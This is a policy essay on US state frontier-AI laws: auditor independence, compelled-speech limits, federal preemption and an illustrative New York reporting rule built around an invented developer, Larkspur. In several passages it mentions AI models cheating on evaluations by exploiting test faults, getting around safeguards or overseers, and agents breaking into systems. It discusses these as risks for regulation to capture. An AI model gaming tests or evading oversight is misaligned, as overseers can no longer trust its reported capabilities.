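Bullock expects Illinois' auditors to compete for business by causing developers as little trouble as possible. Each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, and he thinks only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit would discourage a developer from hiring one that approves everything.

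Supporters of private verification think competition could improve verifiers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which campaigns for this approach, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Fathom was the source of SB 813, according to the California Senate Rules Committee (2026). Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the FRONTIER Act because it licenses verifiers instead of fixing detailed technical standards in statute. Both arguments depend on verifiers having a reason to compete on quality.

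| Safeguard | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment can't depend on the result | Yes | Pay must be reasonable, and other interests mustn't impair independence | Yes | Left to conflict-of-interest rules |
| Officials review the methods | No | The auditor must only list the standards it applies | As part of the application | Yes, and they must find every element adequate |
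| Officials can remove a bad auditor | No licensing system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who receives the findings | The developer, which publishes a summary | The developer | No rule on individual audits | The developer and the government, at the same time |

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes a ban on tying an auditor's payment to the result, but this solves only part of the problem. An auditor that earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep it as a client for five years still has $8 million in future fees to lose after its first report, which can affect its judgement even if nobody mentions it.

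AB 1405 has more specific rules on independence. An auditor can't evaluate its own work, assign anyone who was materially involved in the relevant work as an employee of the client in the past 12 months, or let its staff negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months after the audit. Without that rule, an auditor could write a favorable report and apply for a job with the client days later.

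The FRONTIER Act has the best protection on paper. Officials would receive each assessment at the same time as the developer, so the developer couldn't officially ask for a softer version first. They could also order another assessment to check a verifier's findings. If two verifiers examined the same model, officials could look for a consistent difference between them, as a study of German banks did with lenders to the same company.

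A verifier would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution. This would punish leniency only if officials noticed it, and a few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the safeguards were adequate. To protect their licenses, verifiers might also make long lists of recommendations, including many that hardly matter.

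The bill would also remove most of the legal threat that Bullock mentions. A licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone could prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that its willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Immunity might persuade more organisations to enter a small and risky market, but the government would then have to catch most lenient verifiers itself.

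Evidence from pollution audits suggests some stronger safeguards. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions.

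Checking an AI risk assessment is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, so rechecking would probably work less well. Random assignment and central payment would be easier to copy, but none of the American texts requires either. The FRONTIER Act's conflict-of-interest rules might add central payment, though the bill's requirement that developers "retain" a verifier suggests that they would choose it.

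Random assignment also needs several verifiers to choose from, and Anthropic has said there aren't yet enough mature organisations to do this work. If only two verifiers had licenses, officials might hesitate to revoke one's license because the other might lack the staff to take over its clients. The FRONTIER Act requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are from the AI industry.

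## Constitutional and federal limits on state reporting rules

A developer could challenge a state's reporting rule in court by arguing that it compels speech, that federal law overrides it, or that it regulates business in other states. The rule's content matters most for the speech argument, because judges are much more tolerant of rules that require specific facts than of rules that require opinions. And a requirement to assess catastrophic risk is largely a requirement to give an opinion.

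### Compelled facts and compelled opinions

The First Amendment restricts a state's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. Courts use three main tests for compelled speech by businesses.

| Test | Usual subject | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial information about what a company sells | The rule is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome |
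| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest without going much further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Noncommercial speech, including most opinions | The interest is compelling and no less restrictive method would work |

The first test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer, Philip Zauderer. He advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court ruled that Ohio could require him to disclose this.

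In 2022, California passed a law that required online businesses to assess how services likely to attract children might harm them, including by exposing them to harmful content. The businesses also had to plan how to reduce the risks and give the assessments to the Attorney General on request. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024) that requiring the assessments probably violated the First Amendment. AEI, a think tank, reports that the court said the law made companies "censors for the State", because each had to decide what content might harm children and then take steps to keep them away from it. The court applied strict scrutiny and thought California could have encouraged voluntary content filters instead.

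In *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, law professor Eric Goldman (2024) predicted that the Ninth Circuit's decision would help invalidate other laws that require risk assessments, including those for AI. But the court said a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be lawful, and it objected mainly to making companies judge which speech was harmful.

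Less than three weeks later, the same three judges decided *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024). California required large social media companies to report their content-moderation policies to the Attorney General, including whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The trial judge had used the lenient *Zauderer* test because companies only had to describe their existing policies, not adopt any of the categories, according to Daily Journal's *California's business reporting law for social media companies raises First Amendment issues*. The Ninth Circuit instead applied strict scrutiny and ruled against California because it thought the reports made companies reveal their opinions on contentious issues in terms chosen by the state. The state later settled and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

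A state therefore can't protect a reporting rule simply by letting each company choose its own policy. That matters for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both rely on developers to describe policies they wrote themselves.

### The climate ruling of November 2026

A more recent decision gives a better idea of where the line between fact and opinion is. California's SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 would require those with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. Business groups challenged both laws, and a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled on November 9, 2026.

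According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the Ninth Circuit let California collect figures on emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys. The court considered the figures factual information that investors could use, and noted that no company had to "attribute culpability" or "assign moral significance to its emissions". The requirement passed intermediate scrutiny, so the court didn't decide whether the easier *Zauderer* test applied. It also credited studies that found mandatory reporting had reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.

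However, the court rejected the requirement to report emissions by a company's suppliers and customers. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to collect these figures from others or estimate them, for instance from industry averages. The court also rejected the climate-risk reports, which would have required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change should affect their plans. The judges considered these subjective judgements on a politically contested subject, and thought California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure.

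The ruling was preliminary, and either side could seek further review. The trial court must still decide whether the rule on suppliers and customers can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, California may lose even the emissions figures that the Ninth Circuit allowed. New York's DIGIT office could reduce a similar risk by making each question in a reporting template independent of the others and stating in the rule that if a court strikes one down, the rest should stay in effect.

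### Three possible requirements for AI developers

A rule on test results would have the best chance in court. DIGIT might ask how many volunteers completed a task with and without the model, which version they used, and whether its filters were on. These are facts about the developer's own product, and customers and investors have reason to want them. The Ninth Circuit let California collect the emissions figures even though climate change is a controversial subject, which would weaken any objection a developer could make that AI risk is controversial too.

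The argument is weaker for a model that a company uses only internally. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit treated reports that drug companies had to file with Oregon as commercial speech, because the reports contained economic information about particular drugs on the market. An unreleased AI model has no customers, so New York would have to argue that the information matters to investors, or show that its rule passes a stricter test.

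DIGIT would also be safer asking developers about their own systems than about other people's behaviour. The number of dangerous requests that a filter blocked is a fact about the developer's operations. An estimate of the harm its customers' users caused would be closer to the supplier and customer figures that the court rejected.

The choice of scoring method could also matter. METR got three very different estimates from one set of tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted cheating. If DIGIT made developers publish only one estimate, developers could object that the state was forcing them to endorse a disputed interpretation. That objection would be much weaker if they had to publish all three and explain how each was calculated.

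A rule that required every developer to publish its estimate of the yearly chance that its model would cause a catastrophe would be harder to defend. The estimate would be a prediction about uncertain events on a contested subject, much like the climate-risk reports. A compulsory label such as "high risk" might be even harder to defend, because the developer would have to describe its model in the state's terms, as in *X Corp.* The label would be easier to defend if it depended on a measured result, such as a 10-point rise in novices' success rate.

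New York would have some good replies. The developer would be describing the danger of its own product, whereas SB 261 concerned how outside events might affect a company. Preventing mass deaths is about as compelling an interest as a state can have. New York also has evidence that voluntary disclosure, the alternative the judges suggested in the climate case, hasn't worked very well. AI companies had been publishing safety frameworks for more than two years when SaferAI reviewed them and gave the median framework a score of 18 percent.

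The requirement might therefore survive even strict scrutiny. But states usually lose under that test, and DIGIT would take a considerable legal risk to obtain a probability that nobody can check.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act already have a milder version of this problem, because they require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The states could argue that a summary merely describes work the company has already done. The trial judge in *X Corp.* accepted a similar argument, but the appeals court didn't.

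Letting developers file their opinions confidentially would ease the First Amendment problem somewhat, since it is less intrusive than making them publish, but it wouldn't remove the problem. The assessments of risks to children were also confidential, and the Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny because businesses had to create them and hand them over.

In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made charities give California's Attorney General a confidential list of their major donors. The case concerned freedom of association, and the Court used a somewhat different test, but one reason the state lost was that officials had rarely used the lists to start an investigation. DIGIT would be in a better position if it could show that its staff read every filing and acted on what they learned.

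A broad ruling against requirements to report confidential opinions would also cast doubt on insurers' confidential ORSA summaries, which contain predictions about future losses and aren't usually considered a free-speech problem. A judge would probably look for a narrower way to decide an AI case.

### Whether New York's courts would agree

The Ninth Circuit's decisions bind federal trial courts in California, where a company would probably challenge SB 53, but not those in New York or Illinois. Courts elsewhere may still find the reasoning persuasive, as Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Paves the Way for California Age Appropriate Design Code* (2024) points out.

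The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has been fairly sympathetic to rules requiring factual disclosures. In *New York State Restaurant Association v. New York City Board of Health* (2009), it upheld a city rule that made chain restaurants post calorie counts on their menus. The restaurants disagreed that calories deserved so much attention, but the court applied *Zauderer* because a calorie count is a fact regardless of how important a restaurant thinks it is. A developer that considered a volunteer trial uninformative could make the same objection to DIGIT's template, and would probably lose for the same reason. The ruling is much weaker support for New York requiring an opinion on catastrophic risk.

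Another compelled-speech case began in November 2026, when the technology trade group NetChoice sued New York over mental health warning labels on social media. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that NetChoice argues the state is forcing companies "to speak the state's preferred message", and that a court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado. A warning written by the state is quite different from a report of a company's own test results, so DIGIT could still defend its template if New York lost.

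### What the president's order can do

On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order against state AI laws that he considered excessive. It required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" laws, including any that might compel developers to report information in violation of the First Amendment. Within 90 days of that list, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to start considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

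The Justice Department formed its task force on January 9, 2026, according to Mondaq's *March 2026*, which names SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws it might target. The Commerce Department missed its March 11 deadline for listing state laws, and Mondaq's *The Curious Case Of Executive Order 14365's Impact On AI Regulation* reported that month that the FCC hadn't started its proceeding because it was still waiting for the list. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) described the year's main federal attempts to override state AI laws as the executive order, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed agency statement, and didn't include an FCC reporting standard.

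The statement that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed in July suggests that federal law overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The FTC is concerned about state laws that might make an AI model's answers less truthful. A rule about reporting test results doesn't require a developer to change any answers, so the statement would have little effect on DIGIT's template even if courts accepted it.

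The order can't displace a state law by itself. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, but a president can't create such a law just by announcing a policy. Congress can override state laws by statute, as the federal AI bills would, or authorize an agency to do so by regulation. Jung (2026), in *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, explains that a federal statute can override state law by saying so expressly, by occupying a whole field such as nuclear safety, or by making it impossible for a company to obey both laws. He argues that the FTC could rely only on the third, and that courts would be unlikely to accept the agency's general ban on deception as a basis for it.

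The FCC has a similar problem. Congress let it regulate communications and override state rules that effectively prevent companies from building telecom networks. In a separate inquiry about those networks, the FCC asked whether it should eventually look at state AI laws too. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia replied that its power to override state rules didn't extend to "decisions made by software", according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026). They have a strong case, since an AI model doesn't become a telephone network when people reach it over the internet. Since 2024, courts also no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

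If Congress gave an agency this power, a detailed state rule would be more likely than a general one to conflict with the agency's standards. Suppose a federal standard required developers to count a cheating attempt as a failure, while New York required them to report only a figure that counted it as a success. A developer might be able to file both reports, but it could argue that New York's rule undermined the federal standard. DIGIT could avoid much of this conflict by accepting a federal report that contained the same facts.

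The federal government can also pressure states without overriding their laws. The order directs the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, and Mondaq estimates that about $21 billion is at stake nationally. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said in Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026) that the executive has limited power to change the conditions on grants that Congress created. In February the White House also sent a memo opposing a Utah frontier AI bill that would have required risk assessments and incident reports. The White House called the bill "unfixable" but gave no legal reason in the memo.

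### Regulating models built in other states

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have long inferred that this also stops a state from interfering too much with that commerce, even when Congress hasn't acted. The president's order says that state AI laws sometimes "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders".

A company might train a model in Texas, employ its safety researchers in California and serve customers in every state. It can't easily build a separate version for New York, so if New York required a particular test before release, the company would probably have to delay the model everywhere. It could also need many more staff to meet different states' reporting rules. If quarterly reports for one state took 24 weeks of staff time a year and all 50 states required entirely different work, the company would need about 25 full-time staff just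 to write reports.

The best reply comes from *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small spaces. The state imports nearly all its pork, so farmers in other states would bear most of the cost of changing barns. The Supreme Court upheld the law, and none of the nine justices accepted that a state law is automatically invalid because it has large effects elsewhere. The main constitutional concern is discrimination against out-of-state businesses, and the RAISE Act applies the same duties to developers from New York and elsewhere.

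*Ross* doesn't protect every state rule. Most of the justices still thought a court could strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighed its local benefits, though they disagreed about whether the pork producers had shown a large enough burden. Filling in a reporting template costs much less than rebuilding barns, and New York could reduce the burden further by accepting a format that other states also use. A mandatory test that delayed releases across the country would be easier to challenge.

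The RAISE Act's limit to models with some connection to New York also helps it against a constitutional challenge. Without that limit, a developer could argue that the state was regulating conduct entirely outside its borders.

The business groups in the climate case also claimed that California was unduly burdening interstate commerce. The trial court narrowed the case to the free-speech claim, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins SB 261's Climate-Related Risk Reporting Requirements* (2025). This suggests developers would do better to focus on arguing compelled speech.

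### Lawsuits against state AI laws

No lawsuit against the RAISE Act had appeared in the news by late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's review of federal efforts against state AI laws doesn't mention any against SB 53 or Illinois' SB 315 either. It describes suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, over Colorado's AI Act, which was mainly about discrimination by automated systems. Colorado replaced that act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court ruled on the suits.

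Frontier developers may have had little reason to sue so far. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI has asked California to make it tougher. The current laws also let companies decide most of what they report. A binding template from DIGIT would give a developer that objected specific questions to challenge, and a trade group could sue on its members' behalf.

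## How a rule could make developers answer for the risks they report

DIGIT hasn't proposed a reporting template, so the rule below only illustrates what New York could adopt. It covers the quarterly summary of internal-use assessments, where the office's rulemaking power is strongest. It mostly requires developers to report facts, because courts are more suspicious of requirements to state opinions.

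*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers report a model's capabilities, usage and safeguards, as well as the company's governance. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give developers "real input" into standards but have government write them.

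### An illustrative rule for New York

1. For each kind of catastrophic risk in the act, the developer must summarise a current assessment of its internal use, or state why it has none. An assessment is current if it covers the most capable model now in use, with its present tools and access.
2. The summary must give the model and version, the extent of internal use, the test method, the result and its statistical uncertainty, the safeguards, and what has changed since the last quarter.
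3. For each result, the developer must give the number of attempts, what counted as a success, and how it treated refusals, cheating and unclear attempts.
4. The developer must explain any departure from its framework during the quarter.
5. A named officer with authority over internal use must certify that the summary is true and leaves out nothing that would materially change an official's view of the risk.
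6. The developer must file an update within four business days if a model in internal use reaches one of its thresholds or gets around a safeguard, if the company starts using a substantially more capable model widely, or if it finds a serious error in an earlier filing.
7. The rule expires after two years unless DIGIT readopts it.

DIGIT can't order an assessment, so Clause 1, on the duty to assess, lets a developer answer that it has none. The developer still decides when and how to test. A company could technically comply by writing "no material risk" beside every item each quarter, but DIGIT could ask for the evidence behind that answer and would at least know which companies kept giving it. The definition of "current" is meant to stop a developer from relying on last year's assessment of a weaker model.

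The required fields set the report's format but leave the choice of test to the developer. The extent of internal use is probably the easiest field to answer badly. A company could count its employees' accounts and leave out hundreds of automated agents, so the rule would need to define "extent" as the number of staff, the number of agents, and the systems that each can change. A company could also write "monitoring" under safeguards without mentioning that it monitors only a tenth of the traffic.

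Clause 3 requires the developer to disclose its scoring rule but doesn't specify which rule to use. A developer that disliked its result could calculate ten versions and put the worst in the middle, where it is easy to miss. Raw counts are a good protection against this because an official can calculate the rates from them.

The clause on departures holds the developer to its own thresholds and promises. It will work well only if these are precise, since it is hard to depart from a promise to act "as appropriate". DIGIT could also require every developer to report what it decided whenever its framework left it a choice. A company could answer without admitting a breach, and officials would see what "as appropriate" had meant in practice.

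Certification determines who signs off, and Americans for Responsible Innovation would similarly make each developer name an officer responsible for its framework. New York's experience with cybersecurity certificates suggests that a signature alone proves little. An officer could sign after getting reassurances from subordinates, without reading a test result. Requiring the signer to have authority over internal use at least ensures that the signer could have restricted the model. The RAISE Act's penalties for false statements fall on the company. New York's penal law already makes it a crime for a person to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains a false statement, but that wouldn't cover an officer who deliberately avoided learning that the statement was false.

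The update clause sets the timing of updates and borrows from securities law. American public companies report quarterly on Form 10-Q and announce certain important events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding an item for AI incidents to the 8-K, based on the 2023 rule for cyberattacks. Under that rule, the four days start when the company decides that an attack was material. An AI developer could exploit a similar trigger by claiming to need three weeks to validate an alarming result. The New York State Legislature addressed this problem in its 72-hour rule for critical incidents. The 72 hours start either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. DIGIT could use the same wording. The update clause has a weaker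 legal basis than the others, because the act itself requires only periodic summaries.

The expiry date doesn't fix any part of the assessment, and DIGIT too could treat the process as a formality, readopting the same questions without reading them. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a federal scheme that would lapse entirely after nine years. Its standards would be updated regularly before then, and no update could lower the margin of safety. That restriction makes sense for safeguards, but a similar one would be a nuisance for a form, because the office should be free to delete questions that no longer produce useful information.

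### A model that crosses its own cyber threshold

Suppose the rule is in force, and Larkspur, an invented developer, has 2,400 employees. Since January, 1,800 of them and 600 automated agents have used its newest model, Larkspur 4. The agents can change the company's code.

Under Larkspur's framework, a model crosses the cyber threshold if it completes half of a set of 20 simulated attacks on company networks. An attack counts as complete if the model reaches a target file by any route. Once a model crosses the threshold, only the 150-person security team may use it until managers have reviewed the safeguards.

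The previous version completed 7 attacks in December. Larkspur 4, after more training, completes 12 on February 16. Managers are busy with a product launch and don't change anyone's access until March 5, 17 days later. The quarterly summary is due on April 30.

Under the present law, Larkspur might send DIGIT this:

> We assessed catastrophic risk from internal use of our models during the quarter, including cyber risk. Capabilities continued to improve, and in March we strengthened our access controls. We consider the remaining risk low.

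The table compares that text with the cyber part of a summary under the illustrative rule.

| Subject | Free-form summary | Summary under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "Our models" | Larkspur 4, February version |
| Extent of use | Not stated | 1,800 staff and 600 agents until March 5; 150 staff since |
| Method | "Assessed" | 20 simulated network attacks, one attempt at each, with filters off |
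| Result | "Capabilities continued to improve" | 12 completed (60 percent); the threshold is 10 |
| Uncertainty | Not stated | 95 percent interval of 39 to 78 percent |
| Scoring | Not stated | Any route counts; 9 by the intended route, 3 through a fault in the test, 8 failures, no refusals |
| Safeguards | "Strengthened our access controls" | Access limits; software checks every agent session, staff check 5 percent |
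| Change since last quarter | "Capabilities continued to improve" | More training; the previous version completed 7 attacks |
| Departure from framework | Not stated | Access limits began 17 days late because of a product launch |
| Signed by | Nobody | Chief technology officer |

Every sentence in the free-form summary could be true. The Attorney General might argue that leaving out the threshold made it misleading, but she would first have to find out that the model had crossed it. DIGIT learns only from the longer filing that the model crossed the threshold, that 600 agents could change the company's code at the time, and that Larkspur broke its own framework.

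The scoring line is useful because the result depends on how cheating is counted. If cheating counted as failure, the model would have completed 9 attacks out of 20, or 45 percent, and stayed below the threshold. If Larkspur discarded those attempts, the figure would be 9 out of 17, or 53 percent. Some of its engineers may sincerely believe that the model never crossed the threshold. An official might reasonably worry more about the three disputed attempts than the nine completed attacks, because exploiting faults in a test environment is the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

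Under the update clause, DIGIT would have heard by Monday, February 22, 67 days before the quarterly deadline and 11 days before Larkspur restricted access. The office couldn't have ordered the restriction, but it could have asked why the framework's limit wasn't in place, which might have led Larkspur to restrict access sooner.

Even the longer filing doesn't show whether 20 simulated attacks make a good test, or whether any agent misbehaved during the 17 days, but it gives DIGIT enough information to ask about both.

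Larkspur also has a reason to leave the departure out of its summary, because failing to follow its framework can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. If it hides the breach and the state finds out, a court might impose up to $3 million more for the false summary. On those figures alone, hiding is cheaper whenever the chance of discovery is below 25 percent ($1 million / $4 million). If the state usually asked for only $200,000 when a company promptly reported its own breach, hiding would be cheaper only if that chance were below 5 percent.

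DIGIT can't promise such a reduction, because the Attorney General brings these cases. But the act ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, so she could announce that she will treat a promptly disclosed breach as less severe. Americans for Responsible Innovation would protect companies that correct their own filing errors in good faith, and would never penalise a developer "for a truthful disclosure alone". That would still allow penalties for the conduct disclosed, which seems right.

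The chance of discovery also depends on employees. The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections, but New York's general labor law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of a law or regulation. This is a modest argument for making the template a regulation, because an employee who reported that Larkspur had ignored guidance would have a weaker claim to protection, although the law also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

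### Reporting on automated AI research

Larkspur has 600 agents, but the act doesn't directly address how much of its research the company now leaves to AI systems. If they do most of it, the next model may arrive sooner than the regulator expects, and fewer people may have looked at how it was made. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* on a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies tell the federal government how they use AI to build their next models.

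The group's August blueprint had already described how such reporting could work. Developers would file every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in how much of their research is done by AI systems. Congress would set four broad categories of disclosure, and an agency would write the measurement rules. The filings would rely on figures that an outsider can audit, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI replaced, would only supplement those figures.

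An example shows the reason for that order. If Larkspur used 100,000 hours of processor time on research in a week, and agents working without supervision used 40,000 of them, the share is 40 percent, which auditors can check against the company's computer logs. Suppose the agents also completed 1,000 tasks. If the company assumes that each would have taken a person two hours, it will estimate that AI replaced 2,000 hours of work. If it assumes six, the estimate is 6,000, and auditors can't tell from the logs which is right. The share of processor time is also an imperfect measure, because a single large experiment can use a lot of computing power without replacing much human thought.

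Americans for Responsible Innovation also proposes that developers report on human review against a fixed test of meaningful oversight. The test includes whether people can and do step in before the company uses the AI's output, and whether the volume of work leaves a supervisor time to assess each action. If Larkspur's agents made 5,000 changes to its code in a week and two reviewers worked 40 hours each, the reviewers would have less than a minute per change. Larkspur could truthfully report that people reviewed every change, but DIGIT would also know how meaningful that review was.

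DIGIT could probably ask for some of this under "extent of internal use", because the act covers the risk that a model gets around its overseers. A full account of research automation would be harder to justify as part of a summary of catastrophic risk, but RAISE Act 2.0 would explicitly require one.

A lighter option is to let officials ask for the figures when they want them. MeriTalk describes a federal bill that would have CAISI track these trends and let its evaluators request developers' internal metrics, including estimates of how much work is done without people and the methods behind them. Representative George Whitesides, who supports the bill, says Washington is "essentially flying blind" on the subject. Requests burden companies less than regular filings, but officials have to know when to ask, and a single answer wouldn't show them how the figures change from quarter to quarter.

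### Objections about cost and secrecy

Even if the summaries took 24 weeks of staff time a year, most of that would be spent copying records that a careful company already has. National Law Review, for instance, advises developers to make someone responsible for each commitment in their frameworks and to keep evidence of how assessments affected decisions. If a company can't say how many attacks its model completed, that is a more serious problem than the time it takes to write the summaries.

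The early updates could take up a lot of staff time if DIGIT drafted the requirement carelessly. A developer that put a new version into internal use every week and spent two working days on each update would use about 20 weeks of staff time a year. So the rule has to require an update only when a model is substantially more capable. Delaney similarly recommends a new report whenever a developer deploys a "substantially more capable or riskier" model internally. A company could try to avoid updates by making many small improvements and calling none of them substantial. Comparing each version with the last one it reported, rather than with the previous version, would prevent that.

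A stronger cost objection is that officials will misread the figures. OpenAI writes that the speed at which its researchers write code and run experiments is "relatively easy to measure, but can be hard to interpret", because other parts of the work become the bottleneck. An agency might see that AI writes 90 percent of a company's code and wrongly conclude that research is going ten times faster. The developer can add an explanation to its filing, but DIGIT needs staff who can judge it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, partly to understand automated research. That is about eight times what New York has budgeted for the whole RAISE Act.

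Secrecy is the more serious objection. A thief could learn from Larkspur's filing which model is worth stealing and which agents can change the company's code, and a competitor could learn how far Larkspur has automated its research. The act requires DIGIT to limit access to these reports to authorised staff and to protect them from intruders, but one office would still hold every large developer's filing.

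DIGIT could reduce the damage from a leak by asking for counts of attacks, not details of how they worked. Larkspur's table, for example, gives the number of attacks the model completed (12) but not how to repeat them. The company could keep the details in its own records, although DIGIT has no express power to inspect those. Americans for Responsible Innovation would keep the filings confidential and publish summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight, which it considers less commercially sensitive than the rest.

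The act's exemption from freedom of information requests covers reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to file the summaries is in section 1422. The exemption most likely covers summaries of assessments made under the framework that section 1421 requires. DIGIT could say so in the rule, but it would be better for the legislature to correct the wording.

### Answering for the report and paying for the harm

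A developer's duty to report a risk is separate from its liability for the harm the risk causes. Suppose that in June, Larkspur's agents break into a hospital's computers during a badly contained test, and the hospital loses $40 million. The Attorney General can ask whether Larkspur told DIGIT the truth on time, but the hospital will want to know whether Larkspur took reasonable care and who will pay for the loss.

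Larkspur could owe the hospital $40 million even if its report was perfect. The state could also penalize it for a false report about a model that never hurt anyone. The New York State Legislature ruled out private lawsuits for violations of the act, so the hospital can't sue over a bad report and would have to rely on ordinary negligence law. The act also preserves Larkspur's right to argue that someone else, such as a contractor that set up the test, was responsible.

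The two duties affect each other when the hospital's lawyers ask for the filings. Exempting a document from freedom of information requests doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering a company to hand it over. Larkspur's February update would then be good evidence that the company knew what the model could do four months before the break-in. Expecting this, Larkspur's lawyers may want every future filing to be as bland as possible.

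Congress removed this worry for railroads by barring the use of their accident reports to the federal government in lawsuits over the accidents they describe. New York's legislature could do the same for AI developers, and might get franker reports. But an injured outsider may have little other evidence of what a developer knew about its model, whereas a railway accident leaves wreckage and witnesses. The protection would also achieve less than it seems to, because Larkspur's test records exist whether or not it files a report, and a hospital with competent lawyers would ask for those too.

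### Whether compliance could become a defence

A detailed rule might let Larkspur argue in court that it answered every question, a senior officer signed, and the state didn't object. American courts generally treat compliance with a regulation as evidence that a company took care, but not as proof, because a regulation usually sets a minimum and a sensible company may need to do more.

Compliance can protect a company completely if a statute gives it that effect. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst during a patient's heart procedure. The Supreme Court rejected the claims over its design and labelling because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device and Congress had barred states from adding to the federal requirements for such devices. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician keep her award for the loss of her forearm after an injection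 of an anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but Congress hadn't passed a similar bar for drugs.

The RAISE Act's wording favours injured people. Section 1424 says that the act's duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws, and that the act doesn't limit existing rights or remedies. Larkspur also couldn't claim that DIGIT had approved its model, because the office doesn't approve anything. And a reporting rule does very little to define reasonable precautions, so describing the 17-day delay accurately wouldn't make the delay reasonable.

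A long official form with a signature at the bottom might still impress a jury. DIGIT could reduce this risk by adding three sentences to the rule. The first would state that accepting a filing doesn't mean the office agrees with it. The second would state that the form doesn't set the standard of care for developing or using a model. The third would forbid developers from telling customers or investors that the state had approved a model's safety. A judge might not have to follow an agency's view of how much weight evidence deserves, so it would be better for the legislature to write the second sentence. The statute could borrow language from Americans for Responsible Innovation, under which compliance would create "no immunity, safe harbor, or presumption against liability".

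The certification clause also helps. If the form were only a list of questions, Larkspur could say that nobody had asked about the fault in its test environment. An officer who has certified that the summary leaves out nothing important can't easily use that excuse.

Developers could fairly reply that they would be doing extra work for no legal benefit, and that a partial defence would encourage them to do it well. This is reasonable when officials have examined the substance of the work. Britain's regulator reads an offshore operator's safety case and can reject it, so its acceptance has some value as evidence. DIGIT would grant a defence for a completed form, before anyone had checked whether the 20 simulated attacks were a good test. A lower penalty for companies that report their own breaches would reward candour with less disadvantage to the people a model might hurt.
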